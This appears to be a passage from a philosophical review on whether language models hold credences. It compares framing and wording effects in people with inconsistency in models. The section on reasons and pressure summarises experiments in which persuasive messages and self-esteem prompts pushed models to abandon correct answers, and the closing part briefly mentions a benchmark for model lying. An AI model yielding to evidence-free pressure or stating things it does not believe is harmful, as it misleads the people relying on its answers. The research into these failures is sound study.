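Lau, in *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, replies that Agamemnon's preferences hold only if all else is equal. Someone can prefer coffee to tea and still choose tea over an expensive, watery coffee. Agamemnon would likewise rather fail his people than murder his daughter, all else being equal, but he still has to decide which option is better overall, and what he calls the options makes no difference to that. Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs,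 and perspectives*, similarly think Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of them. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, objects that Bermúdez pays too little attention to whether the descriptions in framing experiments are equivalent.

Lau's reading seems right if Agamemnon can weigh everything up and reach a verdict. If he can't, McKenzie and colleagues offer a simpler defence than Bermúdez's, which is that rational people needn't be able to rank every pair of options. Someone might value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no exact figure. If they choose the hat over $15 after one description and the $15 after another, neither choice is worse by their own standards. The person isn't exactly indifferent either, since an extra dollar might not decide the choice.

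Bermúdez does not extend his defence to the classic experiments, because he thinks people in them fail to notice that the descriptions are equivalent and revise their answers when someone points it out. The evidence for this is mixed. In an experiment by McKenzie and colleagues, 45% of people rated beef differently after reading "85% lean" and "15% fat". Given the chance to revise their ratings with the descriptions side by side, only 15% of all participants did. Those who had rated the beef differently thought it slightly reasonable to do so, and arguments on both sides hardly changed their minds. They could be wrong about what is reasonable, but their answers count against Kahneman's claim that people who show framing effects wish they didn't.

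Bermúdez's defence may work for choices, but it doesn't carry over to probabilities. Agamemnon has different reasons for and against the act when he thinks of it as "murder" than when he thinks of it as "obedience", but he has no reason to think his daughter more likely to die under one name than the other. Incomplete preferences are a closer match, because evidence may support only a range of probabilities, such as 35% to 55%. A person could then be excused for giving different numbers within that range, but not outside it, and if they recognised that the two questions were equivalent, they could repeat their earlier number. Most of the defence for giving different probabilities therefore has to come from information in the wording.

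### Changes that carry no information

In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. The researchers had rigged the wheel, but the participants took the number to be random, so it gave them no information that could justify changing their estimates.

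A typing error may suggest that a researcher is careless, but it isn't evidence of which emotion a text expresses. An answer's position could be a clue if people usually put the most likely answer first, but not for a respondent who knows that the order is random. Order effects are again easier to defend in choices than in judgments of fact. It isn't irrational for an Ohio voter with no preference between two candidates to pick the first name on the ballot, but someone who knows the answer to a factual question should give that answer wherever it is listed.

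The same distinction applies to language models, which learn from text in which people choose their words for reasons. If people tend to ask "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" when they have doubts, that wording might reasonably lower a model's confidence a little. The inference would be sensible even if it was mistaken because a researcher's software had generated the wording. But when researchers shuffle the options, the letter A beside an answer is no evidence that the answer is correct, and a remark about a phone battery is no evidence about a stock. To separate the two kinds of change, researchers could tell a model that they had picked the wording at random and see whether the effect shrinks. They could also check whether the effect runs in the direction that speakers' habits would justify. If the model's confidence still moved by as much after the warning, inference from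 the wording would be a poor explanation, though the model might also have failed to use the warning.

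## What separates a lasting respondent from a model that starts afresh?

People carry memories from one interview to the next, and commitments such as opinions their friends have heard them defend. Someone who recognises a reworded question can repeat the number they gave before, if they remember it. A language model without stored memory starts every conversation from the same weights, so it can't draw on its earlier answers. Some differences between survey respondents and models weaken the comparison between their answers, while others make it fairer than it looks.

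### Memory and replay

People can look more consistent than their judgments are because they may remember an earlier answer and repeat it. A model that gets the same question in two separate conversations can't remember its first answer, so any agreement between its answers comes from its weights and the prompts. In this respect, a repeated question is a harder test for a model than for a person. Split-sample experiments compare the two more fairly, because each person answers only one form of the question and has no earlier answer to remember.

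The lack of memory also lets a researcher ask a model a question in one wording, return the conversation to the moment before the question, and ask it in another. To return to that moment, the researcher has the model process the earlier transcript again. Companies often move conversations between servers, and the new server usually rebuilds the model's internal state in the same way. Beckmann and Butlin point out in *Where is the Mind?* (2026) that the rebuilt state is almost identical to the original, with only tiny rounding differences. Nobody can run this experiment on people, so survey researchers have to ask somebody else to find out what a respondent might have said to the other wording.

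Some AI agents save notes and load them into later conversations, which makes them more like a lasting respondent. Such an agent can look up an earlier answer and repeat it, but the loaded text also becomes context for every new question. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models mathematics and science problems, either alone or with irrelevant material such as Shakespeare's plays. All five generally reasoned less when the prompt contained extra material. When Gemini 3 Flash had already solved an unrelated problem in the same conversation, it used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on science questions, though its accuracy hardly changed. Stored memory could therefore make some answers more stable and others less so.

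### Groups and single systems

Most of the human effects are differences between groups, whereas most of the model effects are differences within one system. Suppose one group gives an event a probability of 40% on average, and another group gives it 50% after reading a list of ways it could happen. The list may have raised everyone's answer by 10 points, or it may have raised one person's answer in five by 50 points and left the rest unchanged. The averages are the same in both cases, but in the second, four people in five satisfied description invariance. If one model moves from 40% to 50% every time the list is added to the prompt, the shift can't be due to a minority of respondents.

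This weakens the comparison wherever it relies on split samples. A ten-point effect in a poll doesn't show that a typical person is as unstable as a model whose confidence moves by ten points. The reverse comparison is no more reliable, partly because a model's token probabilities are often so close to 0 or 1 that the size of an effect means little.

Studies that question the same person more than once are a better match for repeated prompting of a model. In these studies, many people changed their answers to repeated policy questions, or rated beef differently when it was described as "85% lean" than when it was described as "15% fat". Individuals are therefore inconsistent too, although memory and the passage of time affect their answers, unlike a model's answers in separate conversations.

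### Whose credence would it be?

Suppose a model assigns a claim a 60% probability in one conversation and 75% in another. If the credence belongs to the weights, one believer has given two answers, but if each conversation has its own believer, the two numbers are more like a disagreement between two people.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2025 against identifying the believer with the model itself, meaning the function that the weights define. According to Beckmann and Butlin, his reasons were that the model is an abstract object, that it doesn't change during a conversation as its instances do, and that it behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent character. The hardware isn't a better candidate, because a conversation can be spread over several servers, each of which may also be handling many others.

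Chalmers prefers the thread, his term for a series of instances that each take over the conversation history from the one before. A thread survives even if the company switches models mid-conversation. Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to threads, meaning we can interpret their behaviour as if they had beliefs. By this standard, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the apartment, so the view doesn't imply that threads have credences in the mentalists' sense.

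Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models ends one possible mind and starts another, because the attention mechanism lets the computation for each new token use stored results from earlier ones. For example, researchers have found that when Claude writes a line to rhyme with "grab it", it represents the word "rabbit" before it starts the line. If another model took over after the first two words, it would receive those words but not the plan, and might choose a different rhyme. Similarly, a new model given a transcript containing "I'm 70% sure" would receive the sentence without the internal state that produced it.

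The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even a single model's successive steps belong to a lasting mind, because only the transcript and similar weights connect them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more information between steps than the transcript does. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. This is good evidence of continuity within a conversation, though that information need not include anything like a belief.

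The believer could also be a persona, a stable character that the model adopts. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes users as interacting with an Assistant character, which later training selects from the many that a model learns to simulate. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) rejects the view that such characters exist only as projections in the user's mind.

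Beckmann and Butlin consider two versions of the persona view. In one, a mind lasts only while a single persona is active in a single conversation. In the other, all conversations in which the same model adopts the same persona belong to one mind. The second version again requires consistency across conversations, because if the Assistant persona was active both times, the same believer gave both 60% and 75%.

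Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that a single prompt telling a model to act as a villain can reverse its quasi-beliefs, which makes them look more like predictions about the context than psychological states. Beckmann and Butlin cite mixed evidence about what happens inside a model. In one experiment, prompting models to play historical figures left their internal representations of truth largely intact. What a model says in such a role may not reveal its credences, just as an actor's lines don't reveal the actor's. But another finding is that the internal signal for "true" depends on the persona, which would make it harder to separate the model's beliefs from the character's.

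Wording effects are still a problem if we treat each instance of a model as the one that holds the belief. Two instances that give different numbers may not contradict each other, but each would have given a different number if the question had been worded the other way. A researcher can check this directly by replaying the conversation with the wording changed.

### Several lines of reasoning about one case

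Smolin and Wilder used a similar method to find out how much of a model's confidence depends on the instance. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about a case, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf, without telling them to settle on a number. They sampled several pieces of reasoning for each case, then sampled several stated probabilities continuing from the end of each piece. Each model gave 750 answers about 30 cases in each of the three domains.

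They then measured the share of the variation within a case that came from differences between the pieces of reasoning:

share = variance between pieces / (variance between pieces + variance within pieces).

The share was typically about 0.5. If a model's answers about one player have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between two answers has a standard deviation of 10 points when they follow the same reasoning and about 14 points when they follow different reasoning. The share alone doesn't show whether the variation is large, because it could also be 0.5 if the answers differed by only a point or two.

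Smolin and Wilder conclude that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the model's. The weights still matter a great deal. Probabilities stated after one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict decisions made after a different piece, though decisions made after the same piece were generally easier to predict.

A model's written reasoning may play a role like that of considerations in Zaller and Feldman's theory, which would make the comparison with people closer in one way. Researchers can read this reasoning and hold it fixed, which they can't do with a person's thoughts.

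The other half of the variation raises a problem for attributing a single credence to each instance. Answers that follow the same piece of reasoning start from the same internal state, so a credence held in that state can't differ between them. The differences must come from how the model turns the state into a number, or from further reasoning before it gives one.

### New information and new wording

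A change in context can give a respondent a reason to change their confidence. Probability theory says how much it should change. If P is a claim and x is a new piece of information, then

Pr(P given x) = Pr(P) · Pr(x given P) / Pr(x).

If x is just as likely whether or not P is true, the last two terms cancel and confidence should stay the same. A remark about a phone battery should therefore not change confidence in a stock forecast. Neither should a paraphrase, unless its wording carries information. But someone who learned that Oslo was in Sweden would have to become less confident that it was in Norway.

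Dies and colleagues (September 2026) built their measure of graded belief stability on such conditional probabilities. For a claim P that a model believes, they define stability as

γ(P) = number of x for which Pr(P given x) > t / number of x,

where x runs over all the other claims in the test that the model doesn't reject, and t is the lowest probability among the claims it believes. Suppose t is 0.4 and the model leaves four other claims open. If "Oslo is in Norway" has a probability of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85 given three of them, but 0.35 given "Oslo is in Sweden", its stability is 3/4.

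They estimated the probabilities by training a classifier on the internal states of 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. To estimate Pr(P given x), they applied a classifier to sentences of the form "Given x, P". The claims were about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. Across the models, the median average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. A claim's probability without x accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability, so stability adds information to ordinary confidence.

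Low stability was only weakly linked to how far beliefs moved under challenge. After a simulated user disagreed with the models three times, less stable beliefs had typically moved only 1 to 3 percentage points more than similarly probable but more stable ones. The confidence interval for this difference lay entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

Low stability can be a fault, but a model may also be right to give up a belief when it considers a claim that conflicts with it. Most claims about other cities have no bearing on where Oslo is, however, so a stability well below 1 in that subject suggests that irrelevant claims also lowered the probability, or that the classifier made mistakes. Dies and colleagues say that researchers would need to vary the relevance and reliability of new information to distinguish needless fragility from proper revision.

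An earlier experiment with invented facts comes closer to doing this. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, put 100 statements into a prompt and then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. With invented statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", models often changed their answers on more than half of the true statements they had previously labelled true. Statements from well-known fiction generally changed fewer answers. The location of an imaginary city is no evidence about a real one, but a page of unfamiliar names might lead a model to treat the conversation as being about an imaginary world.

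Rodionov and colleagues showed Qwen3-32B unfinished solutions to mathematics problems and asked how confident it was in them. It gave the highest possible score to 62% of the solutions when the prompt contained only the problem and the solution, and to 90% when about 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came first. The solutions were word for word the same in both cases, and the extra text was no reason for higher confidence.

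### Reasons and pressure

People who see they have been inconsistent can revise or defend their answers. In the beef experiment, most people who had given two different ratings kept them. A language model can also reconsider, but in the published tests, researchers mostly ask the model to check its work or argue with it, rather than show it two of its own conflicting answers.

Rodionov and colleagues interrupted models with "Wait, let's check everything again" and found that this helped less when irrelevant text stayed in the prompt. Gemma 4 31B had solved 67.0% of a set of olympiad problems with Shakespeare in the prompt. Checking raised this to 68.3% if the text stayed and 71.8% if the researchers removed it. Qwen3.5-27B gained less, 0.7 points with the text and 1.5 without it. The cause of a mistake can therefore still affect a model while it is checking its work.

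Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to persuade six models from 2024 to change their answers to yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and whether a text was hateful. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence, and had GPT-4o write messages that argued for the wrong answer using repetition, logic, claims of credibility or emotional appeals. After each of up to four messages, the researchers asked the question again and left that exchange out of the conversation so it could not influence later answers.

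Resistance was the percentage of questions on which a model did not move from the right answer to the wrong one. The average over the three subjects ranged from 3.5% for Llama 3.2 3B to 71.7% for GPT-4o-mini. Larger models were not always more resistant, since the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scored 49.3% and the 72-billion version 32.5%.

Some of these changes could be responses to apparent evidence, because a model can't always tell when a statistic is made up. But someone who is 95% sure has odds of 19 to 1, so a message should bring them down to 50% only if it is 19 times as likely to appear when they are wrong as when they are right. Simple repetition hardly meets that standard. The published scores average over the four kinds of message, so they don't show how much each kind contributed.

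The clearest signs of pressure come from changes that did not alter the arguments. In one, a system message assigned the model a trait such as low self-esteem. In another, the model had to give a confidence score from 0 to 5 with each answer. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's resistance.

| Condition | General facts | Medicine | Hateful texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive messages only | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
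| With a message about self-esteem | 64.5% | 24.9% | 68.1% |
| With a request for confidence | 82.9% | 43.3% | 62.4% |

A remark about self-esteem contains no medical evidence, so the drop of about 18 points on medical questions can't be a response to evidence. The remark had smaller or opposite effects on most of the other models' scores. Asking for confidence lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, though it often raised resistance in the two weakest models.

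Huang and colleagues contrast this with 2007 research by Petrocelli and colleagues, which they take to show that repeatedly expressing an attitude makes people more resistant to persuasion. If so, the same request could strengthen a person's commitment and weaken a model's. The comparison is loose because stating an attitude isn't the same as rating one's confidence in a fact, and nobody tested both groups with the same procedure.

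A person who notices a mistake can remember it next time, but a model without stored memory loses the correction when the conversation ends, unless its developers change the weights. Huang and colleagues tried changing the weights by training each model on 400 cases in which it had given in. GPT-4o-mini's resistance on the test cases rose from 60.1% to 98.6%, while that of Llama 3.3 70B barely changed, from 13.1% to 13.7%. But every argument in the experiment was for a wrong answer, so a model that ignored all arguments would have scored 100%. The researchers would also need to test GPT-4o-mini with good arguments against wrong answers to find out whether it had learned to resist pressure or just to ignore all arguments.

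## Does human inconsistency excuse inconsistency in models?

A model assigns probabilities to tokens, but a credence applies to a proposition, so researchers need a rule for deriving credences from token probabilities. Hofweber and colleagues' rule leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure". A rule that included them would have to combine the probability of a word with the degree of confidence that the word expresses. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to turn a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" into a single credence.

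Even a rule that solved this problem would need a question to put in the prompt. Rewording "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" can change the probabilities, so the choice of a single wording seems arbitrary. Averaging over wordings still requires choosing which ones to include. If a rule gives 0.8 after neutral questions and 0.6 after questions that hint at doubt, the average is 0.75 when three quarters of the questions are neutral and 0.65 when one quarter are. Keeling and Street allow that some method of this kind might work, but they want an independent reason to think that the average would reflect a model's credence.

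In "On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models", Keeling and Street find it plausible that models have credences but call the evidence inconclusive. They worry that even if models do have credences, researchers could be wrong about nearly every one they attribute, because their methods fail to detect them.

Keeling and Street also compare models with people. They suggest that a credence may dispose a person to report numbers close to it, although any single report is an unreliable guide. This account covers reports that scatter around one value, but not reports that consistently cluster around different values depending on how the question is worded.

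The arbitrary choice of wording is a problem for research on people too, although Keeling and Street don't say so. In the 1948 poll about communist reporters, neither order of the questions was neutral. If we had only one answer from a person, a rule for inferring their attitude from it would be just as arbitrary.

### What coherence asks of a model

Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for calling something inside a model belief-like. It should be accurate on matters about which the model can be expected to have information, and the model should use it to produce its output. It should be coherent, which includes staying the same when a sentence is reworded and working for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". It should also be uniform, meaning that one method of decoding works across subjects. A model could meet the rewording requirement and still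 lack uniformity if it stored the truth about cities differently from the truth about numbers.

A failure of coherence can come from the method of measurement rather than the model. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers to tell from a model's internal states whether a sentence was true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not" to a set of common facts, the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The classifiers had probably learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences. The drop is therefore weak evidence about whether the model itself tracked the truth.

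More recent results are better. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four requirements. Large models did well on accuracy but only moderately on coherence. Changing their internal states along the decoded direction reliably changed their behaviour, and the same direction worked across subjects when the researchers trained their classifiers on varied data.

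Hofweber and colleagues ask whether a model should be coherent at all. Someone who falsely believes he is a head chef is making a mistake, because beliefs are supposed to be true. Imagining it would not be a mistake. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are supposed to help it predict text, whether or not they are true. If questions that begin "Is it true that" are more often answered "no" in the training text, such a model should give "Yes" a lower probability after that wording, and the resulting inconsistency is not an error that needs an excuse.

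Hofweber and colleagues argue that when further training rewards a model for truthful answers, truth becomes part of what its internal states are for, and the model ought to be coherent for the same reason people should. They rely on a 1998 proof by the philosopher James Joyce that incoherent credences are always less accurate than some coherent alternative. The idea also applies to rewording because, as with an inner crowd, the average of two different answers has less squared error than the two answers have on average. Someone who says 40% to one description of a trial's outcome and 50% to the other would therefore lower their total squared error by 0.005, whatever the outcome, by saying 45% to both.

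A model that falls short of this norm can still have credences. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave coherence out of their definition of credence, and count incoherence against the model's rationality instead. Their definition also fixes the question as "Is it the case that p?", so an answer to another wording doesn't count as a second credence. Keeling and Street don't discuss this definition, but their objection applies to it, because the choice of that question needs a defence.

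It is also hard to say whether incoherence in a particular model is a fault. If a model learned from contradictory text and was then trained to be truthful, its two training goals conflict, and an inconsistent answer may come from reproducing the text well. Hofweber and colleagues describe a related experiment meant to separate the two goals, in which researchers trained a model from scratch on partly artificial text with a controlled amount of incoherence. The model's probabilities appeared to track that amount.

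### The parity argument

Several researchers make the comparison with people themselves. Smolin and Wilder point out that the contradictions others have cited against models all occur in people. Herrmann and Levinstein say that people are coherent enough for theories of belief to be useful, and apply the same standard to models. None of them sets out a full argument from human inconsistency, but their remarks suggest one:

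1. People's reports of confidence change when a researcher rewords the question.
2. People have credences nevertheless.
3. If people can have credences despite such changes, so can models.

It follows that such changes alone don't show that models have no credences.

There is good evidence that people's answers change with wording, but less of it concerns confidence than the size of the survey literature suggests. Most of the surveys asked for opinions and compared groups. The unpacking experiments asked for probabilities, but their longer descriptions mentioned specific cases and didn't always raise the estimates. Hardly any of the evidence comes from asking one person for the same probability in two plain paraphrases, the closest match for Keeling and Street's example. The premise that people's confidence changes with wording is still plausible, since people have changed their answers for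 slighter reasons.

The claim that people have credences rests on much more than their reports. Someone who thinks it will probably rain takes an umbrella, moves the picnic indoors and remembers the next day that they expected rain. If the same person tells one interviewer 70% and another 80%, we still have plenty of other evidence that they expected rain. Without that evidence, the inconsistent reports would leave us much less sure that they did.

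A model's reports of its confidence are weaker evidence than a person's. Keeling and Street note that models learn to imitate human language, so a model might say "75%" whether or not it has a credence. But there is now evidence about models besides their reports. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, one number predicted most of the strongest models' decisions, and Kumaran and colleagues made a model decline fewer questions by changing its internal activity.

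Because of this difference in background evidence, the same inconsistency can count against models more than against people. Suppose a system with credences changes its answer after 60% of rewordings, and a system without them after 80%. Each change then multiplies the odds that a system has credences by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The table uses these invented figures and assumes the changes are independent.

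| Changed answers observed | Person: probability of having credences | Model: probability of having credences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 50% |
| One | 98.7% | 43% |
| Five | 96% | 19% |

Five changes of answer barely affect the conclusion about whether the person has credences, but they greatly affect the conclusion about the model. So the argument shows that inconsistency can't rule out credences in models, but inconsistency can still count against them. The human evidence matters because it helps us estimate how often a system with credences changes its answers. If people, who have credences, change their answers as often as systems without credences would, a change of answer is no evidence either way.

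### Perhaps people don't have them either

Someone could accept that models and people are alike and conclude instead that neither has credences. In the 2018 book *The Mind Is Flat*, the psychologist Nick Chater argues that people improvise their thoughts and have no store of hidden beliefs and preferences. Wilson and Hodges similarly described attitudes as temporary constructions. If they are right, a person may have no exact degree of belief about the trial until someone asks for one, and the premise that people have credences is doubtful.

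The evidence that people construct their answers is a better argument against exact credences, such as being 83% sure, than against degrees of confidence in general, such as being fairly sure. Chater also helped develop the Bayesian sampler, a model in which a person works out each estimate from a few remembered or imagined cases. They need no stored number, but their estimates still depend on what they have learned, and they will usually rate a likely event as more probable than an unlikely one.

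If people have only rough credences, it would be unfair to demand exact ones from models, so small effects of wording are excusable in both. For example, a model that gives a claim 60% after one wording and 75% after another rates it more likely than not both times. But a shift from 27% to 73% is too large to be consistent with even a rough credence, whether it occurs in a model or a person.

### Different kinds of change

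The premise that models can have credences if people can have them assumes that models' answers change in similar ways to people's. Some changes are compatible with a steady belief, because the respondent has learned something from the wording or is expressing the same opinion on a new scale. Neither is a reason to doubt that the respondent had an opinion.

We can't extend this tolerance to every change in a model's answers. When a model tends to pick whichever answer is labeled A, as many did in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' tests, its choice may not depend on the claim at all. People are also swayed by irrelevant things, as in the wheel of fortune experiment, but their answers usually still depend on the question.

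Researchers could test whether a change in wording affects more than the probability a model reports. They could ask for the probability in two wordings, each in its own copy of the conversation, and then present the same decision in both copies. If the reports differed but the decisions didn't, the wording would probably have affected only the report. If the decisions differed too, the wording would have changed whatever guides the model's behaviour. The prompt for the decision would have to avoid repeating the reported number, since the model might just act on that number.

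### Theories of credence

Whether human inconsistency excuses inconsistency in models also depends on what a credence is. One tradition, associated with the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, identifies a person's credence with the price at which they would buy or sell a bet. On this theory, someone who sets different prices for two descriptions of the same event has no single credence in it. The same is true of a model that accepts a bet in one wording and refuses it in another. Human inconsistency doesn't excuse the model's, because the inconsistent person lacks a single credence too.

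Philosophers have found serious problems with the betting theory even for people. Rabinowicz and Eriksson, in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, point out that whether you would accept a bet depends on your degree of belief after the offer, which the offer itself may change. If a stranger offers you generous odds on rain, you may start to wonder what they know. Offering a model a bet likewise changes its prompt, which may change its answer. Another difficulty is that people can be confident of something without caring about money. Some philosophers conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a basic concept rather than define it through bets or preferences.

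A broader theory identifies a credence with a pattern of dispositions, including dispositions to say, infer and do certain things. A few inconsistent answers needn't destroy that pattern in people or in models, so the parity argument works fairly well on this theory, provided the model shows enough of the rest of the pattern. Some versions of the theory also require conscious experience. On those versions, a model could behave exactly like a believer without being one.

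On the interpretationist view, a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, explains that this requires a standard of rationality. Without one, we could make sense of any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and desires, so the attribution would be uninformative. Wilder adds that people don't fully meet such standards either. David Chalmers similarly says that a core of consistency is enough for interpretation to get started, even if a model is too inconsistent to have a view on some subjects.

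The parity argument is strongest on this view, because people and models face the same test and neither has to be perfect to pass. But it doesn't excuse every model. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, but that this may not be so for early ones. Even though people are inconsistent too, a weak model still has to be as predictable as they are, or at least predictable enough, to pass.

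Mentalists think of a credence as an inner state that helps to cause behaviour. For them, effects of wording are weak evidence against a model having credences, because a stable state could produce varying reports. But for the same reason, the human case is little guide to models. People have such a state behind their changing answers, but that doesn't make it likely that a system built differently has one. Researchers need to look inside the model, as Mendozza and Søgaard did. If the decoded state were only moderately coherent, that would be a more direct problem than inconsistent replies.

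Evidence about a model's internal states isn't enough to establish what it believes either. Keeling and Street point out that an internal state could carry information about what is true without being a belief, for example if it were a desire that happened to correlate with the truth. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* holds that research on internal states must also study behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accordingly consider both internal representations and dispositions to act.

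### Thermometers and forecasters

Human inconsistency does not excuse inconsistency in a model when the user only wants a reliable number. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees lying flat and 23 degrees standing up is faulty, even if people are poor judges of temperature. Likewise, a forecaster whose probabilities depend on irrelevant wording is less accurate than they could be, whatever other forecasters do.

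But people are useful despite their inconsistency, which does show that a source of information needn't be perfectly consistent. A small inconsistency also adds little error. If two answers about the same event differ by d, giving their average both times lowers the squared error by d²/4 per answer. For a difference of 10 percentage points this is 0.0025, compared with a squared error of 0.25 for always answering 50%. For a difference of 40 points it is 0.04, sixteen times as much. Dies and colleagues take a similar view of coherence inside models. They think approximate coherence is enough to make probability theory a useful framework, and that departures from coherence are something to study rather than a reason to abandon the framework.

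How much inconsistency is tolerable depends on the use. Suppose that one way of describing patients lowers a model's estimate of their risk of kidney disease by ten percentage points for everyone. A hospital that screens the hundred patients at highest risk will still choose the same people, provided it describes them all in the same way. But a hospital that screens everyone above 20% will miss the patients whose estimates would otherwise have been between 20% and 30%.

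More capable models tend to be more consistent. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, checks that a model's answers to related questions agree before treating them as its belief, and larger models passed these checks more often. But consistency is a poor substitute for testing quality directly. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld had models rate critiques on philosophical and other conceptual topics, using 398 pairs that differed only in wording. For each pair, he estimated the squared difference between a model's average ratings, then divided it by the variance of the model's ratings across the whole dataset. A model therefore can't look consistent just by giving everything nearly the same rating.

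Across 32 models, inconsistency correlated with error on the rating task at 0.19, or 0.38 after Oesterheld left out one extreme case. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and relatively weak model, was among the most consistent. Oesterheld also tried more than a hundred combinations of prompt and temperature on GPT-5 Nano to see whether those that made it more consistent also made it more accurate. The correlation was 0.24, and a similar test on the older Claude 3 Haiku found almost none. Training models to give the same answer to reworded questions might therefore improve their judgment a little, but it could also make them consistently wrong.
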